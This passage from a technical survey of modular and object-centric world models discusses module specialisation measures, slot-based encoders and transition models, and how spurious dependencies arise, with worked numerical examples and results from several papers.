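| Modular | $\sum_m p_m f_m(x, c)$ | The whole input, $x$ and $c$ |
| Modular-op | $\sum_m p_m f_m(x, c)$ | The rule number $c$ only |
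| GT-Modular | $\sum_m p_m f_m(x, c)$ | The experimenters: module $c$ gets weight 1 |

"GT" means ground truth. Given enough capacity, each model in the table can compute everything that the models below it can. A large monolithic network could therefore behave exactly like a perfectly specialised one, so the comparison is about which solutions training finds.

### Measuring collapse and specialisation

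A modular network can fall short by leaving some modules unused, which Mittal and colleagues call collapse, or by using every module for every rule. They compute their measures from a table $A$, whose entry $A_{rm}$ is the average weight of module $m$ on examples of rule $r$. The rules are equally frequent, so a module's overall share $p(m)$ is the average of its column.

The following table has the pattern that they use to illustrate collapse, with the weights simplified to 0 and 1.

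| | Module 1 | Module 2 | Module 3 | Module 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rule 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share $p(m)$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

*Collapse-Worst* is $1 - R\,\min_m p(m)$. Module 3's share, $p(3)$, is zero, so the score is 1, the worst possible. *Collapse-Avg* measures underuse across all modules.

*Inverse mutual information* measures how little the active module reveals about the rule:

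$$S_{IMI} = 1 - \frac{1}{\log R}\sum_{m,r} p(m,r)\,\log\frac{p(m,r)}{p(m)\,p(r)}.$$

With base-2 logarithms, the sum here is 1.5 bits. Identifying one of four rules takes 2 bits, so the score is 1 − 1.5/2 = 0.25. The missing half bit is the information needed to tell rule 3 from rule 4.

*Alignment* is the distance between $A$ and the nearest table with exactly one 1 in each row and each column. Moving the 1 for rule 3 from module 4 to module 3 produces such a table and changes two entries by 1 each, so the distance is 2 before scaling.

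*Adaptation* measures whether module use follows changes in how often each rule occurs. The experimenters draw new rule frequencies, sort both the frequencies and the modules' shares of use, and add up the absolute differences. For example, if the four rules occur with frequencies 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the modules' shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0 and 0.3, the sorted lists differ by 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 + 0 = 0.2. The reported score is the average of this sum over many draws.

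| Measure (0 is best) | One module per rule | Table above | Every weight 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse-Worst | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Inverse mutual information | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Alignment, before scaling | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Adaptation, for the frequencies above | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Collapse and specialisation need separate measures, as the last column shows, because a network that spreads its weight evenly has neither collapse nor specialisation. Mittal and colleagues suggest load balancing, a training penalty that pushes modules towards equal use, as one possible remedy. By itself, this penalty cannot ensure that each module takes a different rule.

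### How far training fell short

The experiment covered between 2 and 32 rules, five model sizes, and tasks that asked for either the number $y$ or only its sign. With repeated runs on different sets of rules, this came to about 20,000 trained models. The published version counts how often each kind of model did best:

| Model | Best of all four | Best of the two without special routing |
|---|---|---|
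| GT-Modular | 61.4% | – |
| Modular-op | 20.5% | – |
| Monolithic | 10.8% | 40.4% |
| Modular | 7.3% | 59.6% |

The ordinary modular network beat the monolithic one in about three in five direct comparisons, though Mittal and colleagues describe its lead as often small. When models with better routing were included, the ordinary modular network performed best less often than the monolithic one. Perfect specialisation clearly helps, but ordinary training rarely produces it.

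With few rules, monolithic networks did about as well as the others and sometimes better. As the number of rules grew, GT-Modular did much better than the others, and collapse and poor specialisation became worse in both models that had to learn their routing. Learned routing specialised better than random weights but left more modules unused.

Comparing Modular with Modular-op isolates the effect of irrelevant input on routing. The input $x$ is independent of $c$, so it contains no information about which rule applies. The Modular network could have learned to ignore $x$ when weighting its modules, but it won about a third as often as Modular-op and showed more collapse. But hiding $x$ from the routing improved specialisation only marginally. Even with exactly the right cue, Modular-op did not learn to give each rule its own module, so irrelevant input is only part of the problem.

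These results apply to networks that blend all their modules with soft weights, whereas RIMs activate a fixed number of them. Mittal and colleagues did not tune the training settings for each model, and they left networks that make a hard choice of modules to later work. Their out-of-distribution tests used more widely spread inputs or sequences of a different length, and they report that the results often closely followed those on in-distribution data.

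### Specialised but not reused

A dynamics model also benefits from reusing functions. Two billiard balls obey the same laws, so a model that learns the laws once can apply them to both. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested whether ordinary networks without built-in modules use separate weights for different functions and the same weights wherever a function recurs. They trained a network, froze its weights and learned a mask that switched off as many weights as possible while the network still performed one subtask. The remaining weights are the part of the network that performs that subtask.

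In one experiment, a network had to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits), with the same input and output units for both operations. The masks that picked out the weights for each operation overlapped most in the input and output layers and less in between, so the network had partly separated the two operations. With only the addition weights left, a feedforward network tended to add even when the input specified multiplication. A recurrent LSTM tended to produce invalid answers instead, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled.

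The second experiment used the same function twice. The network received four numbers and had to output $a + b$ and $c + d$ through separate units. The networks learned two adders, although a single one would have been more efficient. The table gives the percentage of correct sums after the researchers kept or removed the weights selected by the mask for $a + b$.

| Network | Weights left | $a + b$ | $c + d$ |
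|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Only those for $a + b$ | 100 | 1 |
| Feedforward | All except those for $a + b$ | 20 | 94 |
| LSTM | Only those for $a + b$ | 100 | 1 |
| LSTM | All except those for $a + b$ | 2 | 100 |

Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. A dynamics model of two balls would then learn a separate copy of the law of motion for each ball. If one ball then moved faster than before, further training would correct its copy and leave the other ball's copy out of date.

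### Which training data allow modules to be recovered

Networks can recover the right modules only if the training data combine them in enough ways. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions that Generalize Compositionally*, studied this with a "teacher" network whose modules they knew and a "student" that learned from the teacher's examples. Each module is a matrix of weights $\Theta_m$. A task mixes a few of them into one layer, $W = \sum_m z_m \Theta_m$, and the student sees inputs and outputs but never the mixing numbers $z_m$. They prove that a student with zero error on the training tasks can also solve every new mixture under three main conditions:

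- Every module appears in at least one training task.
- The tasks connect the modules, so that no group of modules appears only in isolation from the rest.
- The student has as many modules and hidden units as the teacher. With one module per task, it could memorise each task separately and learn nothing about what they share.

An example with six modules shows why the second condition matters. Suppose the training tasks use modules 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6. The student has trained on every module, but it will probably fail on a task that uses 1 and 6. The hidden units of a network have no fixed order, so the student may store modules 1 to 3 with the units in one order and modules 4 to 6 in another. No training task adds together modules from both groups, so the mismatch causes no error until the test. Adding tasks that use modules 3 and 4 forces one order for all six modules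 and fixes the failure.

Even under these conditions, the student recovers the modules only up to a linear transformation. For example, it might store $\Theta_1 + \Theta_2$ and $\Theta_1 - \Theta_2$, and obtain $\Theta_1$ as half of their sum. Such a student handles every new task correctly, although neither of its modules matches one of the teacher's. Good performance on new combinations therefore does not prove that each module has learned one process.

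The theorem applies to perfect solutions and does not guarantee that gradient descent will find one. In experiments, modular students did well on module combinations absent from training, while two monolithic methods did poorly. When the researchers withheld one module from training, the modular students did worse than the monolithic ones. They also failed when every training task used a single module, because such tasks never connect the modules. Students somewhat larger than the teacher learned better. But with more than eight times the teacher's hidden units and twice its modules, recovery was noticeably worse when modules were simply on or off in each task.

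Later work weakened the case for modular architecture but still found that the conditions on the training data matter. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, trained ordinary fully connected networks on similar tasks, each of which combined up to 3 of 16 modules. They varied how they described the task to the network, from a list of the modules to a set of worked examples. On new combinations, the networks explained 95 to 100 per cent of the variation in the correct outputs. Larger networks did better, although they had more capacity to memorise. Performance still fell when the training data left out a module, split the modules into unconnected groups or rarely included some modules. Redhardt and colleagues add that architecture still affects how much data a network needs.

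Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* that when a skill was withheld from reinforcement learning, language models could use it in new combinations only after practice on problems that combined it with other skills.

### What modularity adds to a world model

Zhou, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks*, tested modularity in world models for a simulated robot arm. The arm learns a series of tasks in order and cannot return to earlier ones. The last task recombines the others. In one series, the arm moves a cube from a red bin to a blue one, then from yellow to blue and from red to purple, and finally from yellow to purple. Of the six series, some recombine movements, some what the robot sees, and some both.

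The benchmark scores forgetting and forward transfer. Forgetting is the drop in performance on earlier tasks, where a performance of 0 is failure and 100 matches a scripted expert. Forward transfer measures how quickly the model learns the final task compared with learning it from scratch, so a high value indicates reuse.

The modular model, PWM, predicts the next state with a mixture of small networks called experts. For each new task, the researchers added three experts and froze the old ones, and a router learned how much weight to give each expert. They compared PWM with TD-MPC2, a similar world model with a single dynamics network. But both models first use an encoder to turn camera images into a compact state. If the encoder keeps changing, the frozen experts receive states that no longer mean what they did when the experts were trained.

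Zhou and colleagues removed this effect by training one encoder in advance on expert demonstrations of all the tasks, freezing it and giving it to both models. Averaged over the six series, the results were:

| Model, with the frozen encoder | Forgetting (lower is better) | Forward transfer (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| PWM (modular) | 3.85 | 36.18 |
| TD-MPC2 (single network) | 34.97 | 38.11 |

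Modularity nearly eliminated forgetting, but the modular model learned the final task no faster. Without the frozen encoder, PWM performed only about as well as TD-MPC2. A robot that learns tasks one at a time could not have such an encoder, because the encoder was trained on demonstrations of later tasks.

Part of the gain comes from freezing rather than specialisation. PackNet, which freezes part of a single network after each task, also reduced forgetting to nearly zero on the same benchmark, although it slowed later learning. PWM also gained parameters with every task, and Zhou and colleagues did not match the models' parameter counts.

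Some evidence suggests that PWM reuses its experts sensibly. While the arm learned to move the cube from red to purple, the router raised the weight of the red-to-blue experts to 1.20 times its earlier level and cut the weight of the yellow-to-blue experts to 0.57 times its earlier level. On the final task of this series, the old experts alone performed almost as well as the full model. But the weights did not follow the expected pattern in three of the six series, all three of which involve several stages. The router learns one set of weights per task, so it cannot switch experts when the arm finishes opening a drawer and starts to pick up a cube.

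### Specialised modules with the wrong inputs

These tests concern which module does which job. Which inputs a module uses is a separate question, and designers sometimes settle it in advance. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes networks that learn functions of the form $\chi[\psi_1(x_1) + \psi_2(x_2)]$. In one design, each input feeds its own module, so neither module can rely on the irrelevant input. The modules learned the correct component functions, and the network generalised far outside its training range.

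Most modular networks do not limit each module's inputs in this way. In GT-Modular, the experimenters choose the correct module for every example, but that module still receives the whole of $x$. Mittal and colleagues drew $x_1$ and $x_2$ independently, so a module could not use one in place of the other. If the two were always equal in training, a module whose correct rule used only $x_1$ could split the effect between them, as the simple door model did with the push and the clock, and its predictions would be wrong when they differed. Its specialisation scores would still be perfect, because they depend only on which module is active.

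The routing can pick up a spurious dependency in the same way. Suppose door A now has a latch. A push opens the door by ten degrees if the latch is off and does nothing if it is on. A network has one module for each case, and both modules are exactly right. In the training data, the latch happens to be off every morning and on every afternoon. The router computes a score

$$w_1 \times \text{latch} + w_2 \times \text{time of day},$$

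where the latch counts as −1 (off) or +1 (on) and the time of day as −1 (morning) or +1 (afternoon). It gives the "latched" module the weight $1/(1 + e^{-\text{score}})$ and the other module the rest. The two inputs always agree in training, so gradient descent from zero gives them equal weights. If both reach 3, the score is always 6 or −6, and the router puts 99.8 per cent of the weight on the correct module.

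If the robot pushes the door one afternoon when someone has left the latch off, the router's score is −3 + 3 = 0, so each module receives half the weight and the network predicts five degrees instead of ten. The model's causal graph therefore has an arrow from the clock to the door, even if neither module takes the clock as an input. Checking for spurious dependencies requires examining the router as well as the modules.

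A designer can hide the time of day from the router, much as Modular-op hides $x$, but only after deciding that it is irrelevant. PWM's router avoids such cues more crudely, because its weights depend only on the task and not on the current state. This also means that it could not respond if someone opened or closed the latch in the middle of a task.

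## Object-centric models: one state per object

Csordás and colleagues found that ordinary networks learn a function twice if they need it for two sets of inputs. Object-centric models avoid this duplication by design. They describe a scene as a set of equal-length vectors, usually called slots, with ideally one slot for each object, and apply the same learned functions to every slot. In a RIMs network, by contrast, each module has its own parameters.

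An object-centric dynamics model has an encoder that turns each image into slots and a transition model that predicts the slots of the next image.

### How an image becomes a set of slots

Many such models use an encoder called Slot Attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced. An ordinary image network first turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, each of which describes one small region and its position. The slots start as random draws from a single learned distribution. The following steps then run several times (three in training):

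1. The slots supply the queries, and the features supply the keys and values. As in ordinary attention, the scaled dot product of key and query gives the score $M_{ij}$ of feature $i$ for slot $j$.
2. The softmax differs from the ordinary one, because the weights of one *feature* add up to one across the slots: $\mathrm{attn}_{ij} = e^{M_{ij}} / \sum_l e^{M_{il}}$. A slot can therefore gain a feature only if other slots lose it, which is why the literature says that slots compete.
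3. Each slot takes the weighted mean of the values. Dividing by the slot's total weight keeps a slot that covers a large region from receiving a much larger vector than one that covers a small region.
4. A GRU combines this mean with the slot's old content, and a small network refines the result. Both have the same parameters for every slot.

Suppose a picture shows two balls, each covering two regions. The left ball's regions have features −3 and −2, and the right ball's have features 2 and 3. Two slots start at 0.5 and −0.1. To keep the arithmetic short, the keys, queries and values equal the numbers themselves, and each slot's new value is its weighted mean of the features.

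| Feature | Score, slot 1 | Score, slot 2 | Weight, slot 1 | Weight, slot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (left ball) | −1.5 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| −2 (left ball) | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 2 (right ball) | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 3 (right ball) | 1.5 | −0.3 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

After this pass, slot 1 is at 1.61 and slot 2 at −1.61, and each still takes almost a fifth of its weight from the wrong ball. The slots are further apart in the second pass, so each takes more than 0.99 of its weight from the right ball, and they move to 2.50 and −2.50, the averages of the two balls. Locatello and colleagues saw the same progression in trained networks, where single slots still covered parts of several objects after the first pass but covered individual objects from the second pass on.

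*When Slots Compete* (2026) describes this procedure as a learned form of soft k-means, a clustering method in which every point belongs partly to every cluster. Only the random start determines which slot represents which ball, so the order of the slots has no meaning.

The network learns without object labels. A decoder turns each slot separately into a picture and a mask, the masks determine how to blend the pictures, and training reduces the difference between the blend and the original image. On computer-generated scenes with up to six simple solids, the masks scored 98.8 with the background excluded, on a scale where 0 is a random grouping of pixels and 100 a perfect one. A network that mapped the features straight to an ordered list of slots scored 60.4. The model still segmented scenes of up to ten objects well when the researchers raised the number of slots from 7 to 11 without further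 training. They expected the method to struggle with complicated backgrounds and textures, because it learns by reproducing pixels.

### Predicting every object from all the others

The Contrastive Structured World Model, or C-SWM, is slightly older than Slot Attention and shows the transition step in its simplest form. Kipf, van der Pol and Welling (2019), in *Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models*, used an image network with a fixed number of output maps, each meant to mark one object, and a shared network that turns each map into a vector $z^k$. The transition model is a graph network with two learned functions:

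$$e^{(i,j)} = f_{\text{edge}}(z^i, z^j), \qquad \Delta z^j = f_{\text{node}}\Big(z^j,\, a^j,\, \sum_{i \neq j} e^{(i,j)}\Big).$$

The first function, shared by all pairs of objects, computes a message from object $i$ to object $j$. The second, shared by all objects, takes object $j$'s state, the action applied to it and the sum of all messages to it, and predicts how its state will change.

C-SWM has no decoder. It learns by making the predicted next state close to the encoding of the real next image. The encoder could meet that goal trivially by giving every image the same vector, so the training loss adds a penalty if the encoding of a randomly chosen other image is closer than a set distance to that of the real next image. *The Impact of Negative Sampling on Contrastive Structured World Models* (2021) examined three changes to how these other images are sampled and found that each had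 a surprisingly large effect on performance.

Kipf and colleagues tested C-SWM on blocks that an agent can push around a grid. They measured the percentage of ten-step predictions that were closer to the true state than to any of a set of other recorded states. C-SWM scored 99.9 per cent. Without messages between objects it scored 89.7, because its predictions could not account for one block obstructing another. Without separate object states it scored 24.1, and a world model trained to reproduce the image scored 6.5.

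These are favourable conditions, since the training data came from random actions that moved each block independently. Results were much weaker in two Atari games. Five slots worked best in Space Invaders and one in Pong, where ten-step accuracy was 11.5 per cent with one slot and 5.3 per cent with five. The encoder also could not separate two identical objects in the same image.

SlotFormer (Wu, Dvornik and colleagues, 2023) replaces the graph network with a transformer. A frozen encoder turns video frames into slots. The transformer takes all the slots from recent frames together, relates them through attention and predicts the slots of the next frame. It then adds this prediction to its input and repeats the process to predict many frames ahead. It encodes the order of the frames but not the order of the slots within a frame, so here too the order of the slots makes no difference.

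### More objects, but still a link for every pair

Sharing functions across objects lets the number of objects change. A graph network trained on three balls computes six messages per step, one for each ordered pair. With ten balls it computes 90, using the same two functions and no new parameters. C-SWM as a whole can't do this, because its encoder has a fixed number of output maps, but a graph network or transformer on top of Slot Attention can.

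The predictions may still get worse as more balls are added. If the edge function has learned to send a message of 0.01 instead of zero between balls that are far apart, the errors at each ball add up to 0.02 with three balls, which may go unnoticed, but to 0.09 with ten.

The structure of the model does not prevent such messages. In C-SWM, every object's next state depends on every other object's current state, and Kipf and colleagues left linking only near neighbours to future work. A transformer has even more connections. With seven slots and six frames, for example, it computes 42 × 42 = 1,764 attention weights per layer, none of them exactly zero. Dividing the state into objects reduces the number of possible connections, but the model still uses all of them. Among later models, *Compete and Compose* adds a rule that picks one partner for each object, and SPARTAN adds a penalty on attention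 links.

### Slots against dense features on new combinations

Researchers often argue that slots help a network handle familiar properties in new combinations, such as a blue cube after training on red cubes and blue spheres. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues tested this claim in a controlled experiment in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (February 2026). They rendered scenes in the style of CLEVRTex (textured solids), Super-CLEVR (vehicles) and MOVi-C (household objects). In CLEVRTex, for example, eight shapes, three sizes and eight materials give 192 possible objects. They reserved a fifth of the objects for testing and trained on 80, 40 or 20 per cent of all objects, which they call the easy, medium and hard settings. On Super-CLEVR, they had to use much smaller shares (10, 5 and 1 per cent) to make the test difficult.

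The network then had to answer questions about the images. One version received the dense output of DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, as 256 vectors per image. The other received seven slots from a Slot Attention model trained to reconstruct DINOv2's output. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on scenes made of the reserved objects. The "small" network that reads the image description has two layers and the "large" one has five. In the last column, the large network received a list of the true properties of every object.

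| Dataset and setting | Dense, small | Slots, small | Dense, large | Slots, large | True properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex, easy | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 | 99.2 |
| CLEVRTex, medium | 58.8 | 71.2 | 70.3 | 73.3 | 97.5 |
| CLEVRTex, hard | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 | 76.2 |
| Super-CLEVR, easy | 60.9 | 60.6 | 68.1 | 64.6 | 93.3 |
| Super-CLEVR, medium | 57.0 | 58.6 | 63.0 | 60.8 | 91.6 |
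| Super-CLEVR, hard | 49.7 | 50.9 | 51.7 | 52.1 | 67.0 |
| MOVi-C, easy | 57.5 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 59.2 | 96.3 |
| MOVi-C, medium | 53.6 | 54.7 | 56.0 | 55.6 | 84.2 |
| MOVi-C, hard | 51.4 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 78.8 |

With the small network, slots did better than dense features in eight of nine cases, by up to 12 points. With the large one, dense features were ahead in all three easy settings and two of the three medium ones, and nearly level in the hard ones, where slots led by at most 0.4 points. The absolute scores in the hard settings also mean little, because a network given only the question, without the image, got 41 to 48 per cent right.

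Kapl and colleagues attribute the slots' advantage to efficiency. On the easy version of Super-CLEVR, the network that answers the questions needed one and a half times as much computation with dense features to match the best result with slots, and ended 3.5 points higher after three times as much. These figures exclude the computation used to train the slot encoder. Slots also did better with fewer training images. On the easy version of MOVi-C, dense features overtook them only with the large network and the full 40,000 training images. With eleven slots instead of seven, the slot model with the large network reached 85.7, 74.3 and 56.8 on CLEVRTex, so it matched or beat dense features in every setting.

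Variety in the training data made more difference than either design. Nearly all models did as well with about 16,000 images from the easy setting as with all 40,000 from the medium one. Even the network that received the true properties fell from 99.2 to 76.2 per cent on CLEVRTex when training covered fewer objects. So even with a perfect description of each object, the next network can learn rules that hold only for the combinations it has seen. The study used still images, so it tested only the encoder of an object-centric dynamics model, not the prediction of what happens next.

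### Hiding whole objects during training

Slots can make a dynamics model worse. Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-JEPA*, built several world models on the same pretrained image features and used them to plan in Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a given position. A model that predicted 196 image patches succeeded in 91.3 per cent of attempts. Replacing the patches with slots, and changing nothing else, reduced this to 60.7 per cent.

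Their explanation is that a model can often predict an object well from its own past, so it has little reason to learn how objects affect each other. Causal-JEPA changes the training task by hiding one or more slots throughout the recent past, except at the earliest step, which identifies the hidden objects. The network has to reconstruct the hidden history from the other objects and the actions, and predict the future of all objects. When the trained model is used, none of the past is hidden.

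Hiding objects raised success on Push-T to 88.7 per cent, compared with 76.0 per cent for the same network without hidden objects. The model's input was about 1 per cent of the size of the patch model's, and planning 50 attempts took 673 seconds, compared with 5,763 for the patch model.

The other test used CLEVRER, a set of synthetic videos of colliding objects with questions about them. Some of the questions are counterfactual, such as what would have happened without a certain object. The table gives the percentage of counterfactual questions answered correctly with each of two slot encoders.

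| Objects hidden in training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoSAUR encoder | 47.7 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 63.6 | 68.8 |
| SAVi encoder | 41.1 | 43.1 | 60.2 | 43.8 | 34.1 |

With the first encoder, hiding more objects kept helping. With the second, hiding two was best and hiding four was worse than hiding none, so the method depends strongly on slot quality. For comparison, SlotFormer scored 47.3 with the SAVi encoder and 11.1 without the part of its training that reconstructs the image.

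Nam and colleagues use "causal" for predictive dependencies that run from past to future and stay stable when training hides objects. They explicitly do not claim to identify causes, and hiding a slot changes only what the network can see. Their central concept is the influence neighbourhood of a hidden object, a smallest set of other variables that contains all the information the rest of the scene provides about that object. They prove that a network must use this set to reach the lowest possible error. They also note that the set may include variables that are informative only because something unobserved affects both them and the hidden object.

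The robot's morning routine shows that an influence neighbourhood need not contain a causal parent. If training hides door A, its motion can be recovered perfectly from either the push or the clock, so each alone is an influence neighbourhood. A network that used only the clock would reach the lowest possible error. Hiding objects might even strengthen a spurious dependency, because a network without door A's past can reduce its error more by using anything that happens to move with the door. Causal-JEPA leaves a comparison with known causal graphs to future work.

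### Causality as a dependency between tokens

Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, give "causality" another meaning, "token-level dependency", where a token is one input item of a transformer. They do not mean causality in the sense of causal inference. Their reinforcement-learning agent, STICA, has a slot encoder and a transformer that predicts the next slots, and it learns to act inside these predictions. The "causal" part is in the two networks that choose actions and estimate their value. For each slot $k$, a small network outputs a score $p_k$ between 0 and 1, and the attention weight from the action to that slot is multiplied by $p_k$. If two slots have equal attention weights and scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the first has nine times the influence of the second.

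On eight tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments full of obstacles, STICA's average score was 12.4, against 10.2 for DreamerV3, a leading agent whose world model has no separate objects. DreamerV3 was clearly better on the simplest task. In tests that removed parts of STICA, the scores $p_k$ contributed a substantial share of the gain, while the object-centric world model alone brought only a marginal gain.

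The scores are not part of the world model, however, so the attention that predicts the next slots remains dense. Because they come from training for reward, the scores identify objects that the agent's decisions depend on, and an object that always appears next to the goal can get a high score without having any effect.

### Failures that remain with the true state

*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) removed the encoder to test whether imperfect slots are the only problem. It trained world models on recordings of experts at four tasks and then gave them new goals in the same environments. In Push-T, for example, the new goal might be to avoid the block instead of pushing it. Every position and action in the new tasks also occurs in the training data, but many of the combinations are rare.

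Some of the models predicted from images, while others received the true state from the simulator, such as the exact positions and angles of the robot and the block. The true state separates the objects at least as cleanly as any slot encoder could. The table gives the success rate of planning with one of the true-state models.

| Training task | Original goal | New goal, free movement | New goal, contact with objects |
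|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 92.7 | 100.0 | 70.7 and 81.3 (two variants) |
| Insert a peg | 74.0 | 92.0 | 16.7 |
| Move a cube | 30.0 | 95.3 | 18.7 |

When the robot only had to move through free space, models given the true state succeeded, but some image-based models failed. DINO-WM, which predicts image patches, dropped from 74.0 to 11.3 per cent success when the task changed from pushing the block to avoiding it, so the failure came from its image representation. When the new goal required the robot to handle objects in an unfamiliar way, the true-state models failed too, and two other designs showed the same pattern. On one of the Push-T variants, the model in the table had a one-step prediction error 476 times as large as on the original task. The original error was only 0.000005, so the ratio overstates the damage, and the success rate is a better measure.

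Nam and colleagues propose that one reason a model may ignore actions is that the expert's behaviour in its training data is predictable. In Push-T, an expert far from the block nearly always moves towards it, so a model can fit the data by predicting that the robot approaches the block, whatever action it receives. To look for this, they replaced the expert's action in recorded states with each of nine alternatives and measured how much the internal prediction of one image-based model changed. It changed less in regions where the goal determined the expert's behaviour. They caution that a weak response does not prove that the prediction is wrong.

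They also argue that a model would handle new combinations of inputs if each variable's next value depended on only a few inputs and training covered all the values of those few that the new task requires. For example, a push at three in the afternoon may be a new combination of push, door and hour but not of push and door, so a model that has learned the door's true rule predicts the result correctly. They assume that the model has learned the true rule, and they do not claim that expert recordings are enough for that.

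### What slots cannot rule out

Slots leave at least three ways for a spurious dependency to arise. In the simplest, the encoder works perfectly but two objects move together in the training data. Suppose that two balls always roll side by side at the same speed or both lie still. A transition model predicts each ball's next velocity as

$$w_1 \times \text{own velocity} + w_2 \times \text{sum of the other balls' velocities}.$$

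The two inputs are always equal in training, so gradient descent from zero ends with both weights at 0.5 and no training error. If one ball then rolls at 2 metres per second while the other lies still, the model predicts 1 metre per second for both. If a third ball joins them and all three roll at 2 metres per second, it predicts 3 metres per second for each. Applying the same function to every ball does not prevent these errors, because the same wrong weights fit the training data for every ball.

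Sharing weights across objects helps if the data contain other pairs of balls that move independently, because the same weights must fit those pairs too, and only $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 0$ fits them. But slots usually also store appearance, so a more flexible function could still learn a spurious dependency between the red ball and the blue one if those two always rolled together.

A slot can also hold parts of two objects. In one of five training runs on a dataset of simple block shapes, Locatello and colleagues found that Slot Attention divided the image into stripes instead of objects. They could recognise the failure by its high reconstruction error, but there may be no such sign in a model trained mainly to predict. The C-SWM paper notes that nothing in the method prevents all slots from storing the same content.

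*HCLSM* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026), a small-company project on robot video, reports a related effect. When the model was trained without making each slot reconstruct a region of the image, it spread the scene over all 32 slots and reached a prediction error of 0.002. With that requirement, the slots began to cover separate regions, but the error was four times as high, and each of the three objects still took up about ten slots. The numbers are tentative because only two of the four training runs survived, but Jaber and Jaber's explanation that a code shared by all slots is easier to predict than separate objects is plausible.

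A mixed slot hides dependencies between the objects it contains from any method that examines the links between slots. If one slot contains both door A and the clock, the model's reliance on the clock to predict the door looks like the door's dependence on its own past. Deleting every link between slots would not remove that reliance.

The background can cause the same trouble. Locatello and colleagues found that Slot Attention usually spreads a uniform background over all the slots. They consider this harmless for separating objects and reproducing images, but a transition model receives everything in a slot, including any trace of the light in the room. STICA adds a separate vector for the background, and without it the agent's decision networks paid much attention to the background. That vector is the same at every time step, so it can hold walls and floors but nothing that changes. The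 encoder would still have to store the hands of a wall clock in one of the slots, where the transition model can use them to predict the doors.

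## Choosing which objects interact or change at each step

C-SWM and SlotFormer link every object to every other at every step. Other models make a hard choice at each step of which object to update, which learned function to apply or which other object to take into account, and ignore the rest. This gives each state its own local graph, which can fit the world better than one fixed graph. But because the choice depends on the state, an unfamiliar value can change which objects the model links.

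### Shared functions with dense interactions

*Object Files and Schemata* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2020) introduced SCOFF, which makes only one such choice. In a RIMs network, a module that follows one ball also has to store the law of motion. SCOFF keeps a separate state for each object, but all objects share a set of update functions. In Pac-Man, for example, each ghost has its own position, but all ghosts share two movement functions, one for their normal state and one for their scared state.

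Each function $j$ is a set of parameters $\theta_j$ for a GRU. For object $k$, with old state $h_k$ and input $z_k$ from the part of the image it attends to, the network computes a candidate update with every function and keeps the best match:

$$\tilde h_{k,j} = \mathrm{GRU}_{\theta_j}(z_k, h_k), \qquad i_k = \arg\max_j\,(\tilde q_k \cdot \tilde\kappa_{k,j} + \gamma_j).$$

The query $\tilde q_k$ comes from the old state and the key $\tilde\kappa_{k,j}$ from the candidate. Because $\gamma_j$ is drawn from the Gumbel distribution, the choice is random, but better matches are more likely to be chosen. During training, gradients are computed as if the choice were soft, so the other functions are also updated.

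For videos of six to eight balls, SCOFF uses eight objects and four functions, so it computes 32 candidates per step and keeps eight. All eight objects then exchange information through ordinary soft attention, so the interactions are dense even though SCOFF makes a hard choice of function.

The functions specialised in simple cases. When a single ball followed one of three kinds of motion, the network used a different function for each kind. Given ten functions for six to eight balls, it used only four and predicted about as well as a network that had only four. In a maze task, agents trained in small rooms reached their goal in larger ones 82 per cent of the time with SCOFF, 56 per cent with a GRU, and 74 per cent with a GRU that had as many parameters as SCOFF. The SCOFF agent had a single object state, so its advantage must come from the choice of function, not from interactions between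 objects.

### A rule, an object and one partner

In *Neural Production Systems*, Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2021) made the interactions sparse as well. The name comes from the production systems of 1980s AI, which stored knowledge as condition-action rules and applied whichever rule best matched the contents of a working memory. In a neural production system (NPS), each rule $i$ has a learned vector $R_i$ as its condition and a small network $\mathrm{MLP}_i$ as its action. The working memory is a set of slots $V_1, \dots, V_M$.

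In the sequential version, the network first picks one rule $r$ and one slot $p$ to change, the primary slot:

$$(r, p) = \arg\max_{i,j}\,(V_jW^q \cdot R_iW^k + \gamma_{ij}).$$

It then picks one slot $c$ as context:

$$c = \arg\max_j\,(V_p\tilde W^q \cdot V_j\tilde W^k + \gamma_j).$$

Finally it applies the rule to the two slots together and adds the result to the primary slot:

$$V_p \leftarrow V_p + \mathrm{MLP}_r([V_p, V_c]).$$

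All other slots stay unchanged. The network can repeat the three operations several times within one time step. The primary slot can also be selected as its own context, in which case no other object affects the update.

In the parallel version, the network picks a rule for every slot at once, and one of the options is a null rule that changes nothing. Each slot that gets any other rule also gets its own context slot.

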